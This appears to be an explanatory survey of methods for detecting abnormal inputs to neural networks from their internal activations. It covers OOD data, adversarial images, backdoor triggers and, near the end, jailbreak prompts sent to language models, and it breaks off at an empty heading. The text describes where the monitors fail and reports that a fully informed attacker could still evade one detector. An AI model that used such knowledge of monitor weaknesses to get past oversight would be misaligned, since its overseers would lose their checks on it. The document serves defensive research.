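# Detecting abnormal inputs from a neural network's activations, gradients and eigenvalues

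## Abnormal inputs, layer activations and how detectors are scored

Abnormal-input detection means identifying inputs that a neural network's training did not prepare it for. Most networks have no way to reject such inputs. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, so one trained only on cats and dogs will label a photograph of a lorry "cat" or "dog", possibly with near-certainty. A detector runs alongside the network, reduces each input to a single number (the score) and flags the input when the score crosses a threshold. Many detectors compute the score from the network's internal activity, such as which neurons respond. Many are also post hoc, meaning that an engineer can add them to a trained network without retraining it.

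### A small classifier

Suppose a network sorts fruit into apples and melons from two measurements, redness *r* and size *s*, each on a scale from 0 to 4. Its first layer has three neurons. Each takes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces a negative result with zero:

- h₁ = max(0, 2r − s)
- h₂ = max(0, 2s − r)
- h₃ = max(0, r + s − 3)

A typical apple has r = 3 and s = 1, which gives 5, 0 and 1. These numbers are the neurons' activations, and together they form the layer's output. A neuron is active when its activation exceeds a chosen threshold, here zero, so the apple activates the first and third neurons. The final layer turns the activations into one number per class, called a logit. The apple logit is h₁ + 4h₃ = 9, and the melon logit is h₂ + 4h₃ = 4. The three neurons feed this final layer directly, so they are the network's penultimate layer. Practical image classifiers have many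 more layers, with far more neurons in each.

The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The apple's probability is therefore e⁹/(e⁹ + e⁴), or 99.3%.

A gradient measures how quickly one quantity changes when another does. Near this apple, the apple logit equals 6r + 3s − 12, so its input gradient, the derivative with respect to the two measurements, is (6, 3). A weight gradient is the derivative with respect to the network's weights, usually of the loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce. With the usual loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class), the derivative for the weight between h₁ and the apple logit is about −0.03, so training on this apple would increase that weight slightly.

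A red glass bead with r = 2.5 and a size too small to register produces activations of 5, 0 and 0 and logits of 5 and 0. The softmax output is 99.3% apple, exactly the same as for the real apple. The two inputs differ inside the network, where the bead leaves the third neuron inactive and the input gradient of the apple logit is (2, −1).

### Four kinds of abnormal input

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the training data, while an in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same source. How different the source has to be is partly a matter of convention. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, applies the term OOD to data from another time, possibly gathered under other conditions. Detection researchers usually use it more narrowly, for an input from a class that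 the network never saw. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) notes that researchers use the names in its title interchangeably even where the set-ups differ. Anomaly detection, for example, allows for some abnormal items hidden in the training data.

An adversarial input is a normal input that an attacker has altered so that the network gets it wrong. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) attacked a Vision Transformer, an image classifier that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. In one test, small changes to the pixels cut its accuracy from 85.3% to 0.4%.

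A backdoor trigger works only if an attacker has interfered with training so that the network responds to a particular pattern in a way the attacker chose. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a square of white pixels that produces the attacker's preferred label. A jailbreak prompt is text that a user sends to a language model to get around restrictions on its output, such as its refusal of dangerous requests.

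Different kinds of abnormal input are odd in different ways. A photograph from an unknown class has unfamiliar content throughout, whereas an adversarial image is almost identical to a normal one. A trigger may not be unusual relative to the training data, since the poisoned training set contained it. A jailbreak prompt can be fluent, ordinary English with an unusual purpose.

### AUROC and FPR95 by hand

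Researchers mostly report two measures. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random abnormal input gets a more abnormal score than a random normal one; 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. In FPR95, "positive" means normal, so a false positive is a missed abnormal input, not a false alarm.

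In this invented example, a detector scores ten inputs, and a higher score means more abnormal. The five normal inputs score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8. The five abnormal inputs score 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10.

| Abnormal input's score | Normal inputs scoring lower | Accepted with the threshold at 8? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | yes |
| 6 | 4 | yes |
| 7 | 4 | yes |
| 9 | 5 | no |
| 10 | 5 | no |

Pairing each abnormal input with each normal one gives 25 pairs. The abnormal input has the higher score in 4 + 4 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 22 of them, so the AUROC is 22/25, or 88%. (A tie would count as half.) For FPR95, 95% of five normal inputs is 4.75, so the detector has to accept all five, which makes the threshold 8. Three of the five abnormal inputs are also accepted at that threshold, so the FPR95 is 60%.

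A single normal input causes both imperfect results. If it scored 4.5 instead of 8, the AUROC would be 100% and the FPR95 would be zero. AUROC averages over every pair of normal and abnormal inputs, while FPR95 depends heavily on the highest-scoring normal inputs. A detector can therefore do fairly well on one measure and poorly on the other.

### When abnormal inputs are rare

Neither measure accounts for how common abnormal inputs are. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) uses AUROC but warns that it is not ideal when one class greatly outnumbers the other.

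Suppose a system receives a million inputs and one in 10,000 is abnormal, so 100 are abnormal and 999,900 are normal. A detector that catches 99% of the abnormal inputs and raises a false alarm on 1% of the normal ones produces 99 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, so about 1% of its alarms are real. Catching all 100 abnormal inputs would barely change that figure. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 normal inputs.

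Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, did this calculation for a medical test and then applied it to computer security. He imagined a small installation that logs a million records a day, about 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, only two thirds of its alarms are real when the false alarm rate is one in 100,000. At one in 1,000, only about 2% are real, and he argued that nobody would bother to respond to the alarms.

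The threshold used for FPR95 is looser still, because it flags 5% of normal inputs by design. In the million-input example, that means 49,995 false alarms for at most 100 correct ones. A detector can therefore have an excellent FPR95 and still be unusable when abnormal inputs are rare. Stricter false alarm rates are also hard to measure. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and its test set has 10,000 images. A detector with a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 would raise about one false alarm on that set, which is far too few to estimate the rate.

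### Softmax confidence and the energy score

The score that takes the least computation is the highest softmax probability, since the classifier already computes it. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline in 2016, and their own results show its weakness. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average probability of the predicted class was 91%. They attributed this to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences in probability. In the fruit network, a gap of 2 between the logits already gives a probability of 88%.

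The probabilities were still useful for ranking. Noise tended to get somewhat lower confidence than digits, and the AUROC was 90%. The AUROC was 95% with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and photographs of scenes as the abnormal data. The method did much worse when the two sources were alike. For a network that labels parts of speech, trained on newspaper text and tested on weblogs, the AUROC was 61%, and the average confidence on the weblog words was 93%. According to *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023), most research on OOD detection uses small datasets that do not resemble the training data and are easy to detect, which often makes detectors look better than they are.

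Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a different way to use the logits. Writing f_k(x) for the logit of class k on input x, their energy score is

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(f_k(x)).

Normal inputs should have lower energy. (The general formula includes a temperature T that rescales the logits, but raising it above 1 made detection worse, so they set it to 1.) The link to softmax confidence is short:

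log(highest softmax probability) = E(x) + (highest logit).

The apple has an energy of −9.007 and a highest logit of 9, while the bead has an energy of −5.007 and a highest logit of 5. For each input, the energy and the highest logit add up to −0.007, the logarithm of its softmax confidence of 99.3%. The difference between the two inputs cancels in this sum, so the softmax gives them the same confidence. Liu and colleagues show the same effect in a real network trained on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

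Replacing confidence with energy on that network lowered the average FPR95 over six OOD datasets from 51.04% to 33.01%, but raised the average AUROC only from 90.90% to 91.88%. On two of the six, house numbers and textures, energy had a better FPR95 than confidence but a worse AUROC, so the size of the improvement depends a good deal on the measure used.

The theory behind energy is weaker than the results suggest, because ordinary training does not determine the energy. Adding the same constant to every logit lowers the energy by that constant but leaves the softmax, and therefore the training loss, unchanged. This weakens Liu and colleagues' argument that training pushes down the energy of normal data, so that energy reflects how probable an input is. In an extreme case from the fruit network, an impossible fruit with r = 25 and s = 0 has logits of 138 and 88. Its confidence rounds to 100%,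 and its energy of −138 makes it look far more normal than any real apple.

Later researchers built on both scores. Among the methods that Salehi and colleagues catalogue, ODIN rescales the logits and slightly perturbs the input before computing the softmax confidence, and ReAct truncates activations and then, by default, computes the energy.

### Looking inside the network

Softmax confidence and energy use only the logits, although the apple and the bead already differed one layer earlier. Active-neuron detectors record which neurons an input activates, or how many. Gradient detectors measure how strongly an output or a loss responds to small changes in the input or the weights. Spectral detectors arrange a layer's outputs as a matrix and compute its singular values or the closely related eigenvalues. Singular values measure the strengths of the matrix's independent directions. For a table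 of how features vary together, the eigenvalues give the variance along each principal direction.

With any of these detectors, a score that works on one kind of abnormal input may fail on another. Guille-Escuret and colleagues tested existing detectors on five kinds of shift, using ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, as the normal data. On the Vision Transformer, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 90.56% for novel classes and 58.45% for adversarial images. ViM, a stronger detector, had 95.76% and 56.85% respectively. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a layer's output lies from the typical outputs for each class, reached 85.64% on adversarial images when averaged over all layers, but only 26.06% on photographs that show two known classes at once. An AUROC that far below 50% means that the detector usually ranked those photographs as more normal than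 ordinary ones.

They suggest one mechanism for such failures. Some detectors treat layer outputs of small overall size as suspicious because images from novel classes generally produce them, but adversarial images may produce unusually large outputs. These detectors would then rank the adversarial images as especially normal. Their benchmark contains no backdoor triggers or jailbreak prompts, so it does not test whether any of the detectors would work on those.

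### What a detector learns from

A supervised detector trains on labelled examples of abnormal inputs, typically by fitting a small classifier to statistics from the network's layers. An unsupervised detector uses only normal data. In *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) object that supervised detectors often do not generalise to anomalies missing from their training examples, including attacks by someone who knows how the detector works.

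The distinction between the two is less clear in practice. ODIN trains no classifier on abnormal inputs, but its users typically tune two settings on OOD examples. Guille-Escuret and colleagues used default values instead, but acknowledged that those defaults came from earlier tuning on novel classes.

Training on examples of abnormal inputs can greatly improve detection when they resemble the abnormal inputs the detector later meets. Liu and colleagues also retrained their CIFAR-10 network to give high energy to a large set of unrelated images from the web, and average FPR95 fell from 33.01% to 3.32%. This version is no longer post hoc, and its energy score has a different meaning. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal solution to this training problem is equivalent to a binary classifier that separates the normal data from the chosen outliers. The 3.32%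 therefore depends on how well the web images represent the six test datasets, and it is not a fair comparison for a detector that has seen only normal data.

An unsupervised detector still needs a threshold, which can be set using only normal data. Raghuram and colleagues choose an acceptable false alarm rate, such as 1%, and set the threshold so that the detector flags about that share of held-out normal inputs. This controls false alarms if the normal inputs seen in use resemble the held-out ones, but it doesn't estimate how many abnormal inputs the detector will catch.

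## Patterns and coverage of active neurons in image classifiers

Several detectors that use active neurons borrow an idea from software testing. Programmers measure code coverage, the share of a program's code that a set of tests runs, because a fault in code that no test runs goes unnoticed. This measure is of little use for neural networks because almost any input runs all of a network's code. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) therefore introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates. In most of the networks tested, a single random input reached 100% code coverage but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

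DeepXplore also generates test inputs. It takes several networks that do the same job, such as steering a car, and repeatedly adjusts an image so that the networks' outputs differ and more neurons become active. When the outputs differ, at least one is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the images by hand. It found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One steering network correctly turned left on a photograph of a road, but on a slightly darker copy it turned right, into the guardrail.

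A serious limitation of neuron coverage is that it treats each neuron separately. Pei and colleagues illustrate the need for coverage with a network that sorts images into faces and cars and has one neuron for noses and another for the colour red. A clown's red nose activates both neurons, and the network might call the clown a car, but random tests would hardly ever include a clown. However, an ordinary face and a red car would together cover both neurons without testing what happens when both are active at once.

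The same thing happens in the fruit network. The apple activates the first and third neurons, and a melon with r = 1 and s = 3 activates the second and third. Together, those two inputs give 100% neuron coverage, but the red glass bead activates only the first neuron, a combination that neither of them produces.

### Coverage and faults

The usual case for coverage assumes that tests with higher coverage find more faults, though Pei and colleagues wrote that high coverage alone might not produce many errors. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the assumption in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They added a term that rewards higher coverage to existing adversarial attack algorithms and examined the resulting test sets. Higher coverage was associated with fewer defects found, less natural images and predictions more skewed towards particular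 classes. They concluded that coverage may not be a meaningful goal for generating tests.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes similar problems found by Yan and colleagues. They retrained networks on images from DeepHunter, a test generator that searches for higher coverage, but the networks' quality did not rise with coverage. DeepHunter was also less effective than projected gradient descent, a standard attack that follows the loss gradient and does not use coverage.

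*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for the earlier successes. Coverage criteria divide a network's possible behaviour into many small regions. Adversarial examples occur throughout these regions, while natural images are sparse. When a search targets both errors and coverage, its results may therefore come from targeting errors. The dispute now extends to newer criteria. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) critically review one that works layer by layer and accounts for the distribution of neuron outputs.

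All of this is evidence against using coverage as a target for generating tests. Detecting abnormal inputs relies on a weaker assumption, that they activate neurons in ways normal inputs rarely do. This could be true even if raising coverage does not help expose faults.

### Storing the patterns from training

In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) look at combinations of neurons. They turn a layer's output into a binary word by writing 1 for each neuron with an activation above zero and 0 for every other neuron. The apple's word is 101, the melon's is 011 and the bead's is 100.

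After training, the method runs the training images through the network again and stores the patterns of those classified correctly, in a separate set for each class. It then enlarges each set to include every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ bits (a Hamming distance of at most γ). This enlarged set is the class's comfort zone. In use, the network classifies an input, and the monitor raises a warning if the input's pattern lies outside the comfort zone of the predicted class.

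If the apple is the only training example of its class, the comfort zone at γ = 0 contains only the pattern 101. The network classifies the bead as an apple, but the bead's pattern, 100, is outside the zone, so the monitor flags it. At γ = 1 the zone also contains 001, 111 and 100, so the monitor accepts the bead. Cheng and colleagues choose γ by raising it gradually on labelled validation images, looking for a value at which images outside the zone are likely to be misclassified.

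They store the patterns in binary decision diagrams, a compact format for sets of binary words. Looking up a pattern takes time at most proportional to the number of monitored neurons, however many patterns the set contains. In practice, the format handles only about 200 neurons. For larger layers, they monitor the neurons that most influence the class output, as measured by the derivative of that output with respect to each neuron's activation. In the penultimate layer, this derivative is the weight between the neuron and the class.

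The first test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and monitored a layer of 40 neurons. The network misclassified 1.19% of the validation images, or 119 per 10,000. The table gives the published percentages as numbers per 10,000 images.

| γ | Images flagged | Errors among them | Share of the 119 errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% |

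Cheng and colleagues stress that at γ = 2 the monitor gives no warning 99.4% of the time and that nearly a third of its warnings correspond to real errors. But it misses 100 of the 119 errors.

The second test used German traffic signs, with a monitor for the stop sign only. At γ = 0 the monitor flagged 32.92% of the images, although the network's error rate was about 3%. At γ = 3 it flagged 4.58%, and the network had misclassified 54.54% of those. All the published percentages for this test match whole numbers of images in a set of 240, which suggests that the last figure is 6 errors among 11 flagged images. Eleven images are too few to say much about how the monitor would perform elsewhere.

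Cheng and colleagues argue that the monitor offers a guarantee that statistical detectors lack. A warning proves that no correctly classified training image of the predicted class produced a pattern within γ flips of the input's pattern. The guarantee covers only the training patterns, and the network can still correctly classify an input with an unfamiliar pattern, as it did for two thirds of the flagged digits at γ = 2. Both tests measured detection of misclassified images from the same source as the training data, so they do not show how well the monitor detects OOD inputs.

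Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to OOD detection in *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*. They take binary patterns from the network's convolutional layers, which scan an image with small filters, and store them separately for each layer and class. They replace the decision diagrams with a ball tree, a data structure for finding nearest neighbours quickly. They use it to find the closest training pattern, so the result can be a graded distance, whereas Cheng and colleagues get a yes-or-no answer at a fixed γ. Olber and colleagues report high performance on several types of network and seven image datasets, and say that binary patterns keep the extra computation low. Comparing two patterns takes little computation because a computer can apply the exclusive-or operation, which marks the positions where they differ, and count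 the marks (*Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception*, 2023).

### The same count with a different pattern

A simpler score would be the number of active neurons. This requires no stored patterns, but it doesn't record which neurons are active. For example, if the training images of one class all produce the pattern 111000 in a layer of six neurons, an input that produces 000111 would get the same score as they do.

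| Input | Pattern | Active neurons | Bit flips from the training pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training image | 111000 | 3 | 0 |
| A | 111100 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 110100 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 000111 | 3 | 6 |

Input C has as many active neurons as the training images but shares none with them. A detector that uses only the count would classify C as normal and only A as abnormal. The Hamming distance gives the opposite ranking, with A closest to the training pattern and C as far from it as possible.

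Patterns carry more information than counts, but they are harder to cover with training data. Six neurons have 64 possible patterns, while the 40 neurons in the MNIST test have about 1.1 trillion, so a training set of 60,000 digits can include only a minute fraction of them. Many normal images will produce patterns that never occurred in training, as the stop-sign results show. Allowing a few flips helps, but even with γ = 2, each stored pattern covers only 821 patterns (itself, 40 that are one flip away and 780 that are two flips away). A count has only 41 possible values, so training data can easily cover its normal range.

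Neither score measures how strongly the neurons respond. The impossible fruit with r = 25 and s = 0 produces activations of 50, 0 and 22. Its pattern is 101, the same as the apple's, so a binary monitor would accept it at any γ.

### Adding the strength of the response

One remedy is to use more than one bit for each neuron. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) uses two bits to record which of four intervals an activation falls in. If the first neuron's intervals are divided at 0, 3 and 10, the apple's activation of 5 and the impossible fruit's 50 get different codes. But the number of bit flips no longer has a clear physical meaning, as *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* points out. If the four intervals have the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11, moving from the second to the third flips two bits, while moving from the first to the third flips only one.

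In *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues use the activations directly, computing each neuron's mean and standard deviation for each class over the training images. A new input gets one vote from every neuron whose activation is within two standard deviations of its mean for the predicted class, and the monitor flags inputs with too few votes. Because each neuron's vote depends on its own usual range, activating the wrong neurons lowers the total.

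Hashemi and colleagues compared voting with a monitor by Henzinger and colleagues that groups each class's training activations into clusters and draws a multidimensional box around each cluster. The boxes capture some of the relationships between neurons, which the votes leave out. To create OOD inputs, they trained networks on some of the classes in a dataset and held back the rest. With thresholds chosen to give similar false alarm figures, voting did about as well as the boxes or better in most cases, and clearly better on CIFAR-10. They still considered both methods too unreliable for industrial use, because detection was sometimes poor and false alarms were sometimes frequent.

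The choice of layer made a large difference. On MNIST, monitoring the fifth layer of an eight-layer network caught 44.6% of the OOD inputs, and monitoring the eighth caught 73.5%. Combining layers five to eight raised this to 80.0%, but the false alarm figure rose from 6.4% for the eighth layer alone to 9.8%. (They define that figure as the share of flagged inputs that were normal, where most researchers use the share of normal inputs that were flagged.)

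Averaging within a layer can also hide strong responses. In a convolutional network, each filter produces a channel, a grid with one activation for each position in the image. Many networks average each channel into a single number, a step called global pooling. If a channel has four positions, activations of 8, 0, 0, 0 and of 2, 2, 2, 2 both average 2. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observed that normal inputs are much more likely than OOD inputs to produce a few large activations within a channel. Their score uses the activations from before pooling and emphasises the large ones. They report that it also improves detection in Transformers.

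### Detectors for adversarial images

An attacker's slight change to an image may leave most of its early activations intact but alter later ones. *NIC* (Neural-network Invariant Checking; Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019) is a detector designed around two such effects. In the first, the active neurons in one layer lead to an unusual set of active neurons in the next. In the second, the usual neurons are active but their activations have unusual values. NIC has a model for each effect, and both are trained only on normal images.

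Modelling which neurons activate which others would be impractical in a large network, since a single layer of one of Ma and colleagues' networks had 802,816 neurons. For each layer, NIC instead freezes the network up to that point and trains a small classifier to predict the final class from the layer's output. It then joins the predicted probabilities from two consecutive layers and uses them to train a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal examples.

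In the paper's illustration, a network classifies birds, bats and dogs. An early layer might predict "bat" because it responds to wings, and the next layer might correct this to "bird". A change from "dog" to "bird" would be much less likely in a normal image. Although the idea concerns active neurons, the detector compares the predictions from each layer. Other one-class models check the activation values in each layer, and a final one combines the results.

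The detector needed both parts. On a CIFAR-10 network, the layer-to-layer models alone caught 52% of the images from an attack that changes every pixel a little, while the value models alone caught all of them. For an attack that changes a few pixels a lot, the layer-to-layer models caught 98% and the value models 63%. The combined detector caught 100% of the images from the first attack and 98% from the second.

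Across all gradient-based attacks, NIC detected every adversarial image on MNIST, at least 91% on CIFAR-10 and at least 89% on ImageNet. Each test used only 100 adversarial images per network. NIC also detected every image with a backdoor trigger in tests on digits and faces. Its false alarm rates were less impressive, at 2.5% to 3.8% of normal images on MNIST and 7.2% to 14.6% on ImageNet in the gradient-based tests.

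Ma and colleagues also tested the detector against an attacker with full knowledge of it. On MNIST, the attacker could still evade it, but needed changes 1.4 times as large on average and 1,200 times as much computing time.

*Using Anomaly Feature Vectors for Detecting, Classifying and Warning of Outlier Adversarial Examples* (Manohar-Alers, Feng and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector called DeClaW. It converts each value entering one chosen layer to a z-score by subtracting the normal mean and dividing by the normal standard deviation. Some of its features count the z-scores below a lower limit or above an upper one. Others are sums, means or ratios over the tails, the centre or the whole distribution.

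Suppose a normal image has z-scores of −0.4, 0.9, 1.2, −1.1, 0.3 and −0.7, and an attacked copy has −2.3, 0.5, 2.6, −0.2, 2.1 and −0.9. With limits of −2 and 2, the normal image has no values in the tails, and the attacked copy has one in the lower tail and two in the upper. The sum of the absolute z-scores, which Manohar-Alers and colleagues found especially good at separating normal from attacked images, rises from 4.6 to 8.6. These features don't record which neurons produced the extreme values, so they would stay the same if the z-scores were shuffled among the neurons.

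DeClaW computes 176 such features, called the anomaly feature vector, and passes them to a small second network. On CIFAR-10, this network correctly identified 96% of adversarial images and 93% of normal ones. It also identified the type of attack with 93.5% accuracy when similar attacks were grouped. Unlike NIC, DeClaW trains on adversarial images, and it was tested on the same 11 attack methods it trained on, so the results don't show how well it would detect a new attack. Manohar-Alers and colleagues acknowledge that they had not tested it against an attacker who knows about the detector, and that it needs testing on more datasets. Its 7% false alarm rate, like NIC's rates on ImageNet, would also be far too high where attacks are rare.

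*Defending Neural Networks with Activation Analysis* (Sperl, 2023) is linked more directly to software testing. Research on neuron coverage led Sperl to train a second network, an "alarm model", on the activations of the first. The alarm model can learn which activations matter, but it too needs adversarial examples to learn from.

### Neuron activation coverage

In *Neuron Activation Coverage*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) brought coverage into OOD detection. Their detector, NAC-UE, measures how common each neuron's current state was in the training data and averages this over the neurons. This group is different from the Liu and colleagues who proposed the energy score.

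The state of neuron i combines its activation zᵢ with its influence on the output:

ẑᵢ = σ(zᵢ · ∂KL/∂zᵢ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−αx)).

KL measures how far the network's output probabilities are from uniform, so its gradient shows how the neuron affects the network's confidence. The sigmoid function σ maps the product to a value between 0 and 1, and α controls how steep the sigmoid is. A neuron that is inactive or has no influence on the output has a state of exactly 0.5.

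Next, the detector needs the density κᵢ of each neuron's states over the training data. Liu, Tian and colleagues estimate it with a histogram. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into M equal intervals and count how many training images put the neuron's state in each one. The density in an interval is the fraction of images in it, divided by its width. The coverage of the neuron's current state is

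Φᵢ = min(κᵢ(ẑᵢ), r)/r,

so a density of r or more counts as full coverage. The layer's score is the average of Φᵢ over its neurons, and the input's score is the sum over the chosen layers. Low scores are abnormal.

Suppose a new input puts a layer's three neurons in states with densities 2.0, 0.3 and 0.05. With r = 1, their coverages are 1, 0.3 and 0.05, and the layer's score is 1.35/3 = 0.45. If a second layer scored 0.80, the total would be 1.25.

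For CIFAR, Liu, Tian and colleagues built the histograms from 1,000 training images, and 50 intervals gave the best results in their tests. With those numbers, the three densities correspond to 40, 6 and 1 training images in the same intervals as the new input. At r = 1, a state has full coverage if at least 20 of the 1,000 images fall in its interval. The upper limit keeps very common states from outweighing rare ones. Without it, the first neuron would contribute 85% of the total density and the third almost nothing, so the third neuron's unusual state would hardly affect the score.

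NAC-UE, like neuron coverage in testing, is based on the idea that neuron states rarely reached by the training data may conceal faults. The critics' findings cast some doubt on this idea, but Liu, Tian and colleagues have some evidence for it. In a separate experiment, they measured how much of each neuron's range from 0 to 1 the training data covered, averaged this over neurons, and used the result to choose between versions of a network saved during training. Across four types of network, this measure followed accuracy on unfamiliar data more closely on average than validation accuracy did. The versions it selected were on average only 0.17 to 1.07 percentage points more accurate.

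### Binary thresholds and the ablations

Liu, Tian and colleagues object to earlier methods that classify each neuron as either active or inactive, because they think a threshold discards useful detail about the distribution of the neuron's activations. They also object that ordinary neuron coverage measures the proportion of active neurons in the whole network and so loses the behaviour of individual neurons.

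Their ablations, experiments that change or remove one part of the method at a time, offer indirect support. The sigmoid pushes states towards 0 or 1 as α grows, making them almost binary at very large values. With only the last block of layers in a CIFAR-10 network, AUROC fell from 93.21% at α = 100 to 54.69%, close to chance, at α = 1,000. But this is not a fair test of binary monitors, because they store whole combinations of neurons, while NAC-UE treats each neuron separately. Great precision does not seem necessary. Reducing the histogram from 50 intervals to 10 lowered AUROC only to 91.80%, while increasing it to 1,000 lowered AUROC to 89.69%, presumably because 1,000 images are too few to fill so many intervals.

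The limit r affected AUROC moderately and FPR95 more strongly. With 50 intervals, density reaches its maximum of 50 when every training image falls in the same interval, so setting r = 50 imposes no limit and the score is a rescaled average density. That version had an AUROC of 90.38% and an FPR95 of 36.70%, compared with 93.21% and 23.50% at r = 1. At r = 0.1, an interval needs only two training images to count as fully covered, and the results were 91.51% and 27.10%. Roughly checking whether an interval contained any training images therefore worked fairly well, but a graded measure worked better.

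The gradient term mattered more. Multiplying the activations by the gradient lowered FPR95 from 35.72% to 16.58% on the last block of an ImageNet network, with iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals as the OOD data. Much of NAC-UE's success may thus come from measuring how neurons influence the output, which plain neuron coverage does not do.

The last ablation varied which layers were used. ResNets, a common family of convolutional networks, have four blocks of layers. The table gives the average AUROC as earlier blocks are added.

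| Blocks used | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last only | 93.21% | 58.37% | 94.57% |
| Last two | 94.35% | 85.25% | 95.05% |
| Last three | 94.46% | 86.94% | 95.23% |
| All four | 94.60% | 86.98% | 95.29% |

Liu, Tian and colleagues say that even a single layer performs well. That is true for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the last block alone did little better than chance. Almost all of the improvement there came from adding the third block.

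### Results on individual datasets

The averages also hide large differences between OOD datasets. The four OOD datasets in the CIFAR tests were handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), close-up photographs of textures, and photographs of scenes (Places365).

| OOD dataset | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.86% | 15.14% | 93.15% | 21.97% |
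| SVHN | 96.05% | 14.33% | 92.40% | 24.39% |
| Textures | 95.64% | 17.03% | 89.32% | 40.65% |
| Places365 | 91.85% | 26.73% | 73.05% | 73.57% |

For the CIFAR-100 network, NAC-UE separated house numbers from normal images well, with an AUROC of 92.40%, but its AUROC was only 73.05% for scenes from Places365. Nine of the 12 other detectors that Liu, Tian and colleagues list for this test had a higher AUROC on Places365, although NAC-UE had the best average over the four datasets.

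The layer ablation suggests a possible reason, though these experiments don't test it. On CIFAR-100, the detector gains little from the last block and depends on earlier ones, which tend to respond to simpler features such as edges and textures. Digits and house numbers differ from CIFAR photographs in those features, but photographs of scenes differ mainly in what they depict, so their early activations could be quite similar to those of CIFAR photographs.

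NAC-UE was more consistent on ImageNet. Its AUROC ranged from 91.45% to 97.9% across three OOD datasets and two networks, a ResNet and a Vision Transformer. It had the highest AUROC in only one of the six tests, on textures with the Vision Transformer, but some competitors varied much more. ASH, which prunes and rescales activations, had a higher AUROC than NAC-UE on iNaturalist with the ResNet (97.07% against 96.52%), but fell to 50.62% with the Vision Transformer, where NAC-UE reached 93.72%.

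## Counts of active neurons in language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Most language models are Transformers, which are stacks of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which processes each token separately. Every layer outputs a list of numbers for each token. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with eight billion weights, has 32 blocks, and each list has 4,096 numbers.

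A layer of 4,096 neurons has far more possible binary patterns than any training set could cover, but a count of its active neurons has only 4,097 possible values. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that neuron coverage differs between ordinary queries and jailbreak prompts, and that a classifier using activation features distinguishes them with 93.61% accuracy. Much of the same group then developed AbnorDetector, a detector described in *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

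### Counting at the last token

AbnorDetector uses the activations at the last token of the input, because attention gives that position access to the whole prompt. For each attention or MLP layer, it counts the activations above a threshold θ:

N(x) = the number of neurons j for which aⱼ(x) > θ.

Suppose a layer outputs the four numbers 0.5, −0.9, 0.15 and 0.3. With θ = 0.2, the first and last exceed the threshold, so the count is 2. With θ = 0.1, the count is 3. The −0.9 is not counted in either case, although it is the furthest from zero.

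Zhou and colleagues set the threshold θ to 0.05 for Llama-3.1-70B, 0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.2 for both Llama-2-7b and Google's Gemma-7b. They based these values on an estimate of how the neurons' peak activations are distributed and on earlier research on coverage. When they changed the Llama-2 threshold to 0.15 or 0.25, more than 80% of the layers ranked in the top half stayed there. The choice of layers is therefore fairly stable, but this test didn't measure how the threshold affects detection.

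### Choosing the layers

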